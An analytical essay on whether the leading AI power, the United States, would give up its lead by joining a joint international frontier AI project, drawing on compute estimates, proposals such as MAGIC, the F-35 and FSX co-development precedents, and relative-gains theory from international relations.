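# Whether the leading AI power would give up its lead by joining a joint frontier project

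## The leader, its lead and the joint project it would be asked to join

In a joint frontier project, several governments would sponsor and oversee the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Members would pool computing power, researchers and models, and share the results under rules agreed beforehand. Researchers have proposed several such projects since 2023. Some of these researchers mainly fear that developers racing each other will build systems nobody can control, while others worry more that one or two countries will end up with all the power such systems bring.

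The leading AI power, today the United States, has the most to contribute to a joint project and possibly the most to lose by joining. One might therefore expect it to stay out, or to join only if it could run the project. Whether that expectation is sound depends first on what the leader is ahead in, and by how much.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To make one, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until its output improves. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in October 2026, has about 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

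Anyone who has a model's weights can copy it and run it, given enough compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run AI). Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, which makes Kimi an "open-weight" model. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access instead.

### How far ahead the United States is

The American advantage is largest in compute. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate each country's share. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimated on October 27, 2026, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report put the American share of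 compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker types.

Counting chips by owner gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years at the end of 2025, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The United States is the leader because these firms are American, but they are private, so a US government that promised compute to a joint project would have to buy or rent it from them or compel them to supply it.

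Chinese developers can use more compute than they officially own. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese customers also rent chips in foreign data centers, which current US rules generally allow. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes that compute.

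Older estimates of China's share were higher. Epoch AI put it at 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, with about three quarters in the United States. That estimate came from a list of individual clusters, so the difference from the newer 10% figure may reflect the change of method as much as any Chinese decline. Even so, the outlook for Chinese chipmaking is poor. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that could fall to around 1% by 2028.

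The lead in the models themselves is a matter of months. For each leading open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on one index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

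Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind when they launched. On this measure, the American advantage in compute has not yet produced a longer lead in models. Raschka's comparison leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights secret, so the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model may be smaller than 93 days.

Other tests suggest a larger lead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, put an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly eight months behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI tested cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. The model reportedly did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested, which is a reason for caution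 about public benchmark scores. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The size of the lead also depends on which skill is measured. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks in July 2026. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet three months later Kimi K3's successor overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index, as Franzen noted. A government that cares about AI mainly as a weapon will see a longer lead than one that cares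 about its use in offices.

All these comparisons concern models that outsiders can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and outsiders can't tell how much earlier. If an American company has an internal model three months ahead of the one it sells, while Moonshot publishes its best work at once, the true lead is about twice the public one. If Moonshot holds models back too, the public figure could be about right. Outsiders already have limited access to some of the strongest American systems. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted a security researcher who worried in June that such restrictions would leave defenders less able to anticipate what was coming. A joint project would presumably want the unreleased models, so pooling would most directly expose the part of the lead that nobody has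 measured publicly.

### Who would be in the project

Proposals differ most in who would join. The leader could build the project with its allies or with its main rival, currently China. Weaker states could also build one without the leader.

In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published "Intelsat for AGI", a design for a project with allies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but roughly means AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual work. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the United States lead the project and make the daily decisions, that other members have real influence over a small number of questions, and that non-members get a broad share of the benefits. The design assumes that the leader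 will not accept much less control. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

A joint project with the rival would require more of the leader, because the rival is the state against which it measures its lead. Proposals range from a joint US–China laboratory to worldwide bodies that include both countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that mid-sized economies pool their compute and talent in a project of their own, to escape dependence on either power.

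The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is one of the most demanding designs for a worldwide joint project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggested that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it together, with an early and credible promise that every other country could join.

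MAGIC's members would enforce its monopoly by banning every training run outside the consortium that used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, based on the models of 2023, and expected to lower it as developers learned to train capable models with fewer operations. Each member would require cloud companies in its territory to block larger runs, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Later they would also track AI chips. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would face export controls on the chips, their designs and chipmaking machines.

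MAGIC would put safety ahead of speed. Its staff would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023, try to make them provably safe, and move on to stronger ones only if they succeeded. They would work in separate compartments on computers cut off from the internet, under secrecy agreements, and could not take similar AI jobs after leaving. The site would have to be secure and neutral, and Hausenloy and colleagues name Singapore as an example. The first products would be scientific advances, such as new medicines, which the consortium could give to every member at little extra cost. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains equitably.

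The leader would give up a lot by joining MAGIC. American companies would have to stop their most advanced work, the best researchers would move to a foreign site or at least to a foreign employer, and the United States would share the benefits with countries that had contributed almost nothing. The paper's main explanation of why states would join applies to the other countries, since those that would otherwise be "sidelined in a technology race" would gain a say over where AI goes. MAGIC chiefly offers the leader a lower risk of catastrophe, which would benefit it no more than any other country.

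Hausenloy and colleagues do not claim to have solved this either. They set aside the political feasibility of the moratorium and the laws needed to enforce it, and present MAGIC as "one positive vision of the future". They also concede that open membership conflicts with security, and suggest that many states could take part in the ban while few took part in the most advanced research. They do not say which states those few would be, which is the first thing a leader would ask. The United States would have great bargaining power over that choice, because a moratorium without it would leave most of the world's AI compute outside the rules.

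### What Washington says it wants

American policy is at odds with pooling AI development with a rival. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI leadership made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race that the United States must win, and calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, which is what MAGIC would do almost by definition.

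Members of the alliance in the Action Plan would be customers. They would use American systems, but American companies would still decide what to build next, so the alliance would not be a joint frontier project.

Since 2022 the US government has tried to deny China the most advanced AI chips by restricting exports, although smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of them (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper for a commission that advises Congress, opens with the reason for this policy, that the contest over AI "will shape the global balance of power for decades." The paper is advice to lawmakers and does not bind the administration, but it is a clear statement that AI matters to Washington for the rank it gives a country among world powers.

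The government's commitment to denial is less certain than it was. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between making deals with Beijing over the controls and strictly enforcing them on chips and compute, with a middle path more likely than either. The two governments also held talks on AI in 2026. Still, selling a rival more chips or agreeing on safeguards with it involves far less cooperation than building the most advanced systems together.

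### The argument that the leader would refuse

The case for expecting a refusal has three premises:

1. The leader has a lead, and values it for the position it gives over other states.
2. Pooling would shrink that lead.
3. Nothing the project offers makes up for the loss.

So the leader will stay out or demand control.

The argument assumes that a state joins only if joining is worth more to it than its outside option, the best it can do otherwise. Economists call this the participation condition. The first two premises concern what the leader would lose by joining. If AI were valuable only for medicines and productivity, a leader would lose little when others caught up, and might gain from their discoveries. The statements from Washington suggest that it does not see AI that way, though a government that talks of dominance in public may still accept something in exchange for it in a negotiation.

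The second premise depends heavily on who joins. If the United States pooled its resources with its allies, they would come closer to it, but their compute and researchers could put the whole group further ahead of China. If it joined a project with China, it would be contributing to the state that Washington most wants to stay ahead of. The premise also depends on what the members share. If Chinese developers will match today's released American models in about three months anyway, the United States would give up about three months of its lead by sharing them. It could give up more by sharing compute, because it has roughly seven times as much as China and its advantage is still growing.

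The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A leader can value its position, expect to lose part of it, and still join if the other members offer enough in return or if going on alone is dangerous enough. Even if the conclusion holds, the leader could still join as the one running the project, since it may then keep much of its position. A demand for control can therefore be either a refusal or an opening bid. If it is an opening bid, whether the project goes ahead depends on what the other members will accept.

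## What pooling would hand over and to whom

People who expect the leader to refuse assume that pooling would shrink its lead. How much the lead would shrink depends on what the leader pools. If it lends chips to a joint project, it can't use them for anything else during the loan, whereas if it shares a model, it keeps the model and loses only exclusive access. The US government itself holds almost none of these assets.

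### The leader's assets

| Asset | Who holds it in the United States | What the leader has left after sharing | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | Mostly cloud companies | Less, while the project uses it | Yes, if the chips stay in the country |
| Compute for running models | Mostly cloud companies | Less, while other members use it | Yes, if the chips stay in the country |
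| Researchers | Mostly AI companies, as employers | Fewer, while they work for the project | Partly: they can come home, but their colleagues keep what they learned |
| Unpublished methods | AI companies, as trade secrets | The same methods, no longer exclusively | No |
| Model weights | AI companies | The same weights, no longer exclusively | No, once another member has a copy |

The companies with the most chips often don't build the best models. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), and much of Google's goes to customers or other parts of the company instead of its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together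 had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million running worldwide. If all three joined a project, they would bring less than a quarter of the world's working AI chips, many of them owned by cloud companies.

The leader could share compute by running the project's jobs on chips at home, and it could stop at any time. If it sent chips to other members instead, it would need their consent to get them back.

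A member that receives a finished model still needs chips to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its compute. Moonshot planned to publish the weights soon afterwards so that companies with spare chips could run the model themselves. Two states with the same weights can therefore get very different amounts of work out of them, since one with five times the compute can run about five times as many copies.

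The leader would receive researchers as well as contribute them. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, and lists British and Canadian researchers among the allies' main contributions. American projects already employ people from allied countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that allies could threaten to ban their citizens from working on AI in the United States.

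The leading power would probably give up the most by sharing its unpublished methods. A model's weights lose much of their value when a better model appears, but a good training method can carry over to later models. If a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, any state that learns the method has in effect doubled its training chips, and will keep that advantage after it leaves the project.

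### Ahead of whom?

Pooling with allies can shrink the leader's lead over them while extending its lead over everyone outside the pool. In an invented example, the leader has 70 units of compute, its allies have 15 and a rival has 15. Alone, the leader has 4.7 times as much compute as the rival. If it pools its compute with its allies, the group has 5.7 times as much. The allies get the same model as the leader, so the leader loses its advantage over them in model quality. It can still run far more copies than they can if each member gets its own chips back after training.

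The gain over the rival is about a fifth, and bad management could easily erase it. If the project wastes more than 15 of the 85 pooled units of compute, or about 18%, the group has less useful compute than the 70 units the leader started with. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread over separate sites. At 1.7 times, 85 units would do the work of 50, and the leader would have been better off alone. A frontier project might do better than that experiment, and it could avoid most of the problem by training in one place, as Belfield recommends.

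The example also assumes that American companies were not already using the allies' chips. If they were renting half of them, pooling would add only 7.5 units. But members might also contribute new money. Forethought's proposed project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would increase the lead over outsiders far more than the allies' existing chips would. Forethought expects that a larger lead could give members time to pause development when needed, but warns that a bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors.

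If the rival joins, the project has all 100 units and no outsider to be ahead of. The rival gets the leader's best model, and the leader's remaining advantage is its greater capacity to run that model, which stays at 4.7 to 1 if every member keeps its own chips. The premise that pooling shrinks the lead therefore holds for a project with the rival, at least for models. For a project with allies, it holds only for the lead over those allies, unless the project is badly run or leaks.

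### What the leader would lose by staying out

A leader that stays out won't necessarily keep the lead it has today. Rivals can imitate its models, steal them, or build on open-weight ones. By joining, the leader would give up the difference between the lead it would have outside the project and the lead it would have inside.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. That gap in capability is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

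Individual releases sometimes bring the rival much closer. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later the gap had widened again to the 93 days that Raschka measured. Compute does not seem to be enough to close it. Amazon has vastly more than Moonshot, but its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on the same day. However, Amazon may not have been trying to build the most capable model it could.

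These figures understate what the leader would lose. Suppose the leader finishes a better model every four months and the rival matches each one four months later, so the rival is always one model behind. If the leader shared a single model, the rival would catch up, but only until the leader finished the next one. In a joint project, the leader would share every model as soon as it was finished, and the rival would stay level for as long as the project lasted. The leader would give up a continuing lead of three to ten months, depending on the measure.

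A lead of a few months could also become much more valuable. Forethought considers a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development enough to make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At a steady rate of improvement, a developer three months behind would need about 18 times as much compute to get the same result. A government that expected this soon would have good reason to refuse to share its newest models, even if it saw little value in a three-month lead in 2026.

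Theft could end the lead much faster than imitation. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies, and the top two are meant to stop determined attacks by states. According to Belfield, no company met even the third level in 2024, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Companies may well have improved since. If they haven't, a state that wants the leader's model weights badly enough may get them whether or not the leader joins a joint project.

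No one can copy a data center in this way, and even smugglers have to bring in chips one shipment at a time. A leader that shared its models but kept its chips at home would be sharing only what rivals can match within months. It would give up much less than if it pooled everything, at least while progress continues at roughly its present speed.

### Ways to transfer less

Several designs would let members use a model without owning it. The simplest is paid access over the internet through an application programming interface (API). A member sends questions to the project's data center and gets back answers, but the weights stay there. The leader can also cut off a member that breaks the rules.

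Belfield also considers a more generous option, in which the project sends the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. These licensees could adapt the model to local needs and sell access to it, while inspectors checked that nobody copied it or gave it dangerous abilities. Running the model in several countries would also give users faster answers. Belfield compares the arrangement to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. But inspectors can weigh uranium and sometimes recover it, whereas a licensee could secretly copy the weights and still have the original to show an inspector.

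How much the leader would give up also depends on where the data centers are. Belfield would build them in the United States and have American agencies guard them. Forethought would put only half of them there and distribute the rest, along with kill switches and split weights, among the other founding members to constrain the United States. The leader would give up more under Forethought's plan, because a host government could seize the chips on its territory.

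Members could get different levels of access. In Forethought's design, governments and companies can buy into the project without getting founders' privileges. Countries that stay out but agree to stop training frontier models get cheap, restricted API access. Belfield expects the United States to have the most access and the largest benefits. Allies would be consulted but would probably not vote.

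All of these limits have gaps. A member with API access can use the model's answers to train its own model, and researchers from a member state can take home the methods they learn. Tighter limits also make the project less useful to the other members. American companies already sell API access to customers in allied countries, so a government that got only API access would gain little by joining, except perhaps earlier access to unreleased models and a promise of continued service.

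### The risk of espionage

If a spy steals the weights from one member, every member loses its lead over the outsider that receives them. Suppose each government with a copy had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of having it stolen in any year. Forethought's design has nine founding members. If each held a copy and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17%. It would be higher if some members were careless, and much lower if everyone worked from one copy in one guarded building.

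The usual warning example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project. Belfield calls Fuchs perhaps the most important of the project's spies, but notes that several others were Americans. Excluding foreigners would have prevented one serious leak but not all of them.

Forethought thinks that a joint project would be harder to secure than one run by the US government alone, but that government involvement could make it more secure than private companies. Belfield also ranks an allied project between the two. American AI development is private today, so joining an allied project could make theft less likely. If Washington took over frontier development and applied military security to it, joining could instead make theft more likely.

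Tight security would slow the work, with or without allies. Belfield says the top two RAND security levels could require intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, work in small windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. Some government sites employ only citizens, but a joint project could not apply that rule without excluding researchers from other member countries. The other restrictions would probably cause some good people to leave AI companies.

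### The F-35 as a test

The United States has already developed one of its most sensitive military technologies, the F-35 stealth fighter, with allies. Belfield treats the aircraft, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds, as the best precedent for an allied AI project. Eight countries joined the development program: the United Kingdom, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada.

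Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion, which is far too high. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, gives development estimates of $34.4 billion in 2001, $55.2 billion in 2012 and $87.4 billion in 2023 in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The 2012 estimate for the whole acquisition, including the aircraft, was $395.7 billion, which is probably the source of Belfield's figure. The Pentagon's newest acquisition estimate is $536.3 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026). Development accounts for about $19 billion of the latest increase, which would bring its total to roughly $106 billion. Belfield compares the program's cost to that of a data center for a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations, but the development cost that governments have shared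 is much smaller than $400 billion.

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) lists contributions from partner countries of $4.5 billion, or 13.7% of the cost of the development phase as then planned. The United States paid the rest, and the agreements did not oblige the partners to share cost increases.

Each partner's role depended on how much it paid. Britain, the only Level I partner, committed about $2 billion. In return it got ten posts in the program office and helped set the aircraft's requirements and choose the contractor. The five Level III partners committed between $125 million and $175 million each. Each had one person in the office and no direct vote on requirements.

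Partner staff at every level could read most of the program's unclassified documents, but some information was for Americans only. Sharing technology with foreign governments and suppliers also required export licences. The program needed more than 400 licences and amendments in its first phase, and officials expected the next phase to need more than 1,000. GAO worried that delays would shut foreign companies out of contracts and that pressure to hurry would lead officials to approve transfers too easily.

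#### Britain and the source code

Software became the hardest thing to share. In March 2006 a British minister, Paul Drayson, threatened to cancel a $21 billion order unless Britain got full access to the aircraft's computer code. The Washington Times (2006) reported that without the code, the jets would in effect remain under American control and could be "switched off" without warning. Drayson told Congress that Britain needed to be able to "integrate, upgrade, operate and sustain the aircraft as we see fit", according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. Australia made a similar demand.

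The threat partly worked. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair issued a joint statement that Britain would keep "operational sovereignty" over its F-35s, FlightGlobal reported. Drayson signed the next agreement that December after receiving what he called "the necessary assurances from the USA". Three years later the Pentagon announced that it would not release the source code to anyone, and that a central facility would write the software and distribute upgrades. Britain replied that it had the data it needed for the time being.

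Moore, Young and colleagues (2010) argued in *U.S. Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* that such restrictions discouraged allies from joining American projects. The restrictions may have done so at the margin, but Britain, the most important partner, stayed in the F-35 program even though the United States kept the most sensitive part of the technology to itself. By August 2026 the aircraft had 19 international customers.

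#### Turkey's removal

Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. It also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. Washington feared that the S-400 could collect data on how to detect the F-35 and that this data could reach Moscow, as Janes explained. In June 2019 the US Department of Defense (2019) began to wind down Turkey's role, but an official said Turkey could stay if it gave up the purchase. Turkey went ahead, and in July the United States removed it from the program.

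AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019) reports that Turkish staff lost access to the program office and that Turkish pilots training in the United States had to leave by the end of the month. Turkey stood to lose more than $9 billion in future work, VOA reported. The United States spent $500 million to $600 million moving production elsewhere. According to The Defense Post, there had been an earlier warning that removing Turkey could delay 50 to 75 jets and that finding new suppliers could take 18 to 24 months, though the Pentagon had been looking for replacements since 2018. The US Air Force later took over jets built for Turkey.

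So the leader could expel a partner and take back most of what it had shared, at a cost that was small for a program of this size. It could not take back what Turkish engineers had learned in more than fifteen years, but that knowledge wasn't enough for them to build an F-35. An AI project that offered only API access could expel a member just as easily. If the project had handed over the weights, it could refuse the member future models, but the member could keep running the old ones on its own chips, without the American parts, pilot training and software upgrades that an F-35 needs.

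## Relative gains: why a larger total may not persuade the leader

A leader could benefit from a joint project and still refuse to join because another member would benefit more. A state's absolute gain is how much better off it is with cooperation than without it, while its relative gain is how much it gains compared with its partner. Much of the case against the United States pooling frontier AI with China concerns relative gains. Political scientists had worked out this logic by the early 1990s, mostly with trade and weapons in mind.

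### Grieco's formula

The concern with relative gains comes from realism, a school of thought that starts from the premise that no world government protects states from one another. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that an insecure state considering a deal that benefits both sides must also ask who would gain more, because its partner might later use the difference against it.

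Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, applied this to cooperation in general. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care more about stopping others from gaining on them than about getting as much as possible for themselves. His formula for what a deal is worth to a state is:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state values a joint project at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If the project would bring the leader 10 and its partner 20, then at k = 0.5 it is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the leader, so the leader joins. At k = 1 the project is worth nothing to the leader, which is indifferent. At k = 1.5 it is worth −5, so the leader refuses, even though joining would bring it a gain of 10.

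Grieco thought that k was above zero even between allies. He expected it to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an old ally, and higher in security than in trade. He also expected it to rise when a state was in decline, or when a partner could easily turn its gains into power. An AI project with China would meet all of these conditions except decline, since the American share of the world's compute is growing.

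The leader refuses once k exceeds V/(W − V), so it is more likely to refuse the more the partner's gain exceeds its own. With a shared AI model, the country that is behind will usually gain more. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test, the partner's scores 80, and together they build one that scores 110. The leader gains 10 and the partner gains 30, so the leader would refuse at any k above 0.5, even though both countries would end up with the same model.

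If the members could divide the gains as they liked, the problem would be much smaller. In the original project, which has a total gain of 30, a leader with k = 1.5 needs only a little more than 11.25 to join, instead of 10. However large k becomes, the leader never needs more than half. A leader that insists on more than half must therefore have another reason, such as a good outside option or a strong bargaining position. But members can't divide a model the way they divide money. To even out the gains, they would have to give the rival a weaker version or less compute, or compensate the leader with something else.

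The political scientist Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two faults in Grieco's formula. One is that it doesn't match Grieco's own statement that a state would turn down an arrangement if it expected its partners to gain relatively more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 and its partner 60, yet under the formula, at k = 0.7, the deal is worth 0.5 to the state, so it should accept.

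Grieco's more serious mistake was to ignore what happens if the state refuses. Lieshout points out that a state will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. The leader should therefore compare U with its outside option, as the participation condition requires. At k = 1.5 the project is worth −5 to the leader, but it would still join if it expected to lose 10 by staying out.

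### Haggling and the fear of cheating

A government that complains about a partner's share may only be haggling for a larger share of its own, without caring what the partner gets. One could test this by offering the leader a choice between a project in which it gains 10 and its partner 20, and a wasteful one in which each gains 9. A leader that is only haggling would choose the first, while one with a k above 0.1 would choose the second, giving up one unit of its own gain to deprive its partner of eleven.

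Bargaining sometimes can't be separated from the pursuit of relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes that any division of a good is ultimately relative. In an AI project, this applies to votes, senior posts and the location of data centers, because whatever one member gets, the others do without. It applies much less to the models, since every member can have a copy.

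Fear of cheating is a separate problem. The scholars Grieco was criticising thought states failed to cooperate mainly because they couldn't trust one another to keep their promises, and that international institutions could help by exposing cheats. Perfect inspections would solve that problem but not the problem of relative gains, because even if every member obeyed every rule, the partner would still gain 20 and the leader 10.

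Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), shows that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement can be easier to enforce but harder to reach. They have more to lose by cheating, but also more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. Governments negotiating over a project to build AGI might expect the terms to last for decades, so they could take years to agree even if none of them cared about relative gains.

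### When a partner could use its gains

Grieco treated k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, as part of what the state wants. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derives it from the state's circumstances. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but one of them may be able to use force later. A partner's larger gain matters if the partner could use it to win a war with acceptable losses. If the losses would be too high, the same gap does no harm and the states can cooperate.

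Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader and its potential partner each hold half of a territory worth 100. Either could start a war with an even chance of winning all of it, but each side would lose 20 in the fighting. Attacking is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30, less than the 50 each already has. If a joint project raises the partner's chance of winning to 60%, attacking is worth 40 to the partner, so it still does better not to attack. But if each side would lose only 5 in a war, the project raises the value of attacking from 45 to 55, which is more than the partner already has, and joining would be a mistake for the leader.

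On this view, a leader has little to fear from allies such as Britain or Canada, which won't attack it however good their AI becomes. A nuclear-armed rival is also unlikely to invade, because the war would be ruinous. But the rival could use some kinds of force with little loss to itself. Better AI could help it break into power grids or government networks without starting a war, so Powell's argument gives the leader more reason to guard models that are good at hacking than ones that are good at designing medicines.

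### More states, less worry

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most between two states and less as the number of states grows. Suppose again that the leader gains 10 and its partner 20. If they are the only two states, the leader loses 10 relative to its partner. If there are three other states that gain nothing, the other four gain an average of 5, so the leader gains 5 relative to that average. By refusing, the leader would give up that advantage, and its partner might find someone else to work with.

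Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) later debated these models. Grieco objected to some of the assumptions, and Snidal replied with another proof that his main result did not depend on them. Even if the proof holds, a leader may worry a great deal about one state and hardly at all about the rest.

Grieco's formula can cover this if we subtract a separate term for each state. Suppose the leader's k is 0.2 towards its ally and 1.5 towards its rival. A project with the ally brings the leader 10 and the ally 20, while the rival gets nothing. The leader loses 2 because the ally gains more than it does, but adds 15 because the rival gains less, so the project is worth 23 to the leader. If the rival also gains 20, by joining or by stealing the results, the value falls to −7. Relative gains are then a reason to join a secure project with allies and to refuse the same project with China. They are also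 a reason to worry about security, since one successful theft could make the project's value to the leader negative.

A worldwide project would dilute the relative gains between any two members, but it would also make cheating harder to detect. Lieshout thinks that states cooperate more readily in groups small enough for everyone to notice when a member fails to do its part. The dilution might also be small, because there is so little compute outside the United States and China that the leader has hardly more than one serious competitor.

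### The FSX fighter

The United States faced a similar choice in the late 1980s, when it agreed to develop a jet fighter, the FSX, with Japan, a close ally. It then nearly abandoned the agreement because many officials thought Japan would learn too much.

Japan had planned to build the aircraft alone. Its military research institute announced in 1985 that it could develop everything except the engine for about $1 billion. The Pentagon would have preferred to sell Japan an American fighter but thought a sale very unlikely, so it proposed joint development, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990). Japan chose the American F-16 as the starting point in October 1987, and the two governments signed an agreement in November 1988 under which Japan would pay the whole development cost, then estimated at $1.2 billion, and American companies would get 40% of the work.

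The Pentagon also demanded a share of the work on the wing. Japan planned to make the wing from composite materials by a new process that needed fewer fasteners, and at first refused to let the American contractor, General Dynamics, produce any of it. American officials were ready to abandon the deal over this. Japan gave in, and General Dynamics got to produce four of the 14 main wing structures. The wing had become a symbol of a fair exchange, even though US Air Force engineers had tested the same basic design in the 1970s and rejected it for combat aircraft, and GAO judged American industry to be ahead in both composites and radar.

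This did not satisfy the critics in Congress and the Department of Commerce. John Heinz, a Republican senator, called the agreement a "fire sale" and complained that Japan would get for about $500 million what General Dynamics had spent more than $7 billion to develop. *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024), a history of the dispute, also quotes Joan McEntee, a Commerce official, who asked whether the project would allow Japan "to narrow the gap with the US in commercial aerospace production". McEntee was worried about relative gains, more in airliners than in fighters.

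American officials feared that Japanese companies would put American aircraft makers under severe pressure, as they had recently done to makers of cars, consumer electronics and semiconductors. The officials feared this even though Japan's output of engines and airframes in 1978 had been worth only about 5% of America's. Lieshout argues that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in gains, which implies that the officials should have worried little. But a leader's sensitivity may depend as much on its experience in other industries as on the size of its present lead.

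#### What Washington demanded

President Bush ordered a review in February 1989, and the United States then made Japan renegotiate. In letters exchanged that April, Japan promised American companies about 40% of the production work as well. It promised the United States access to any FSX technology it wanted. Technology derived from the F-16 would be free, and the United States could buy what Japan had developed alone. Japan could not pass American technology to a third country without permission.

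Washington also limited what Japan could learn. Bush promised that Japan would get access only to the computer codes "essential to complete the project", as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. GAO's account of the limits shows how finely officials divided the aircraft:

| Part of the F-16 | What Japan got for the development phase |
|---|---|
| Airframe | Production drawings and some design data, such as wind tunnel results |
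| Fire control computer | Source code with sensitive parts removed |
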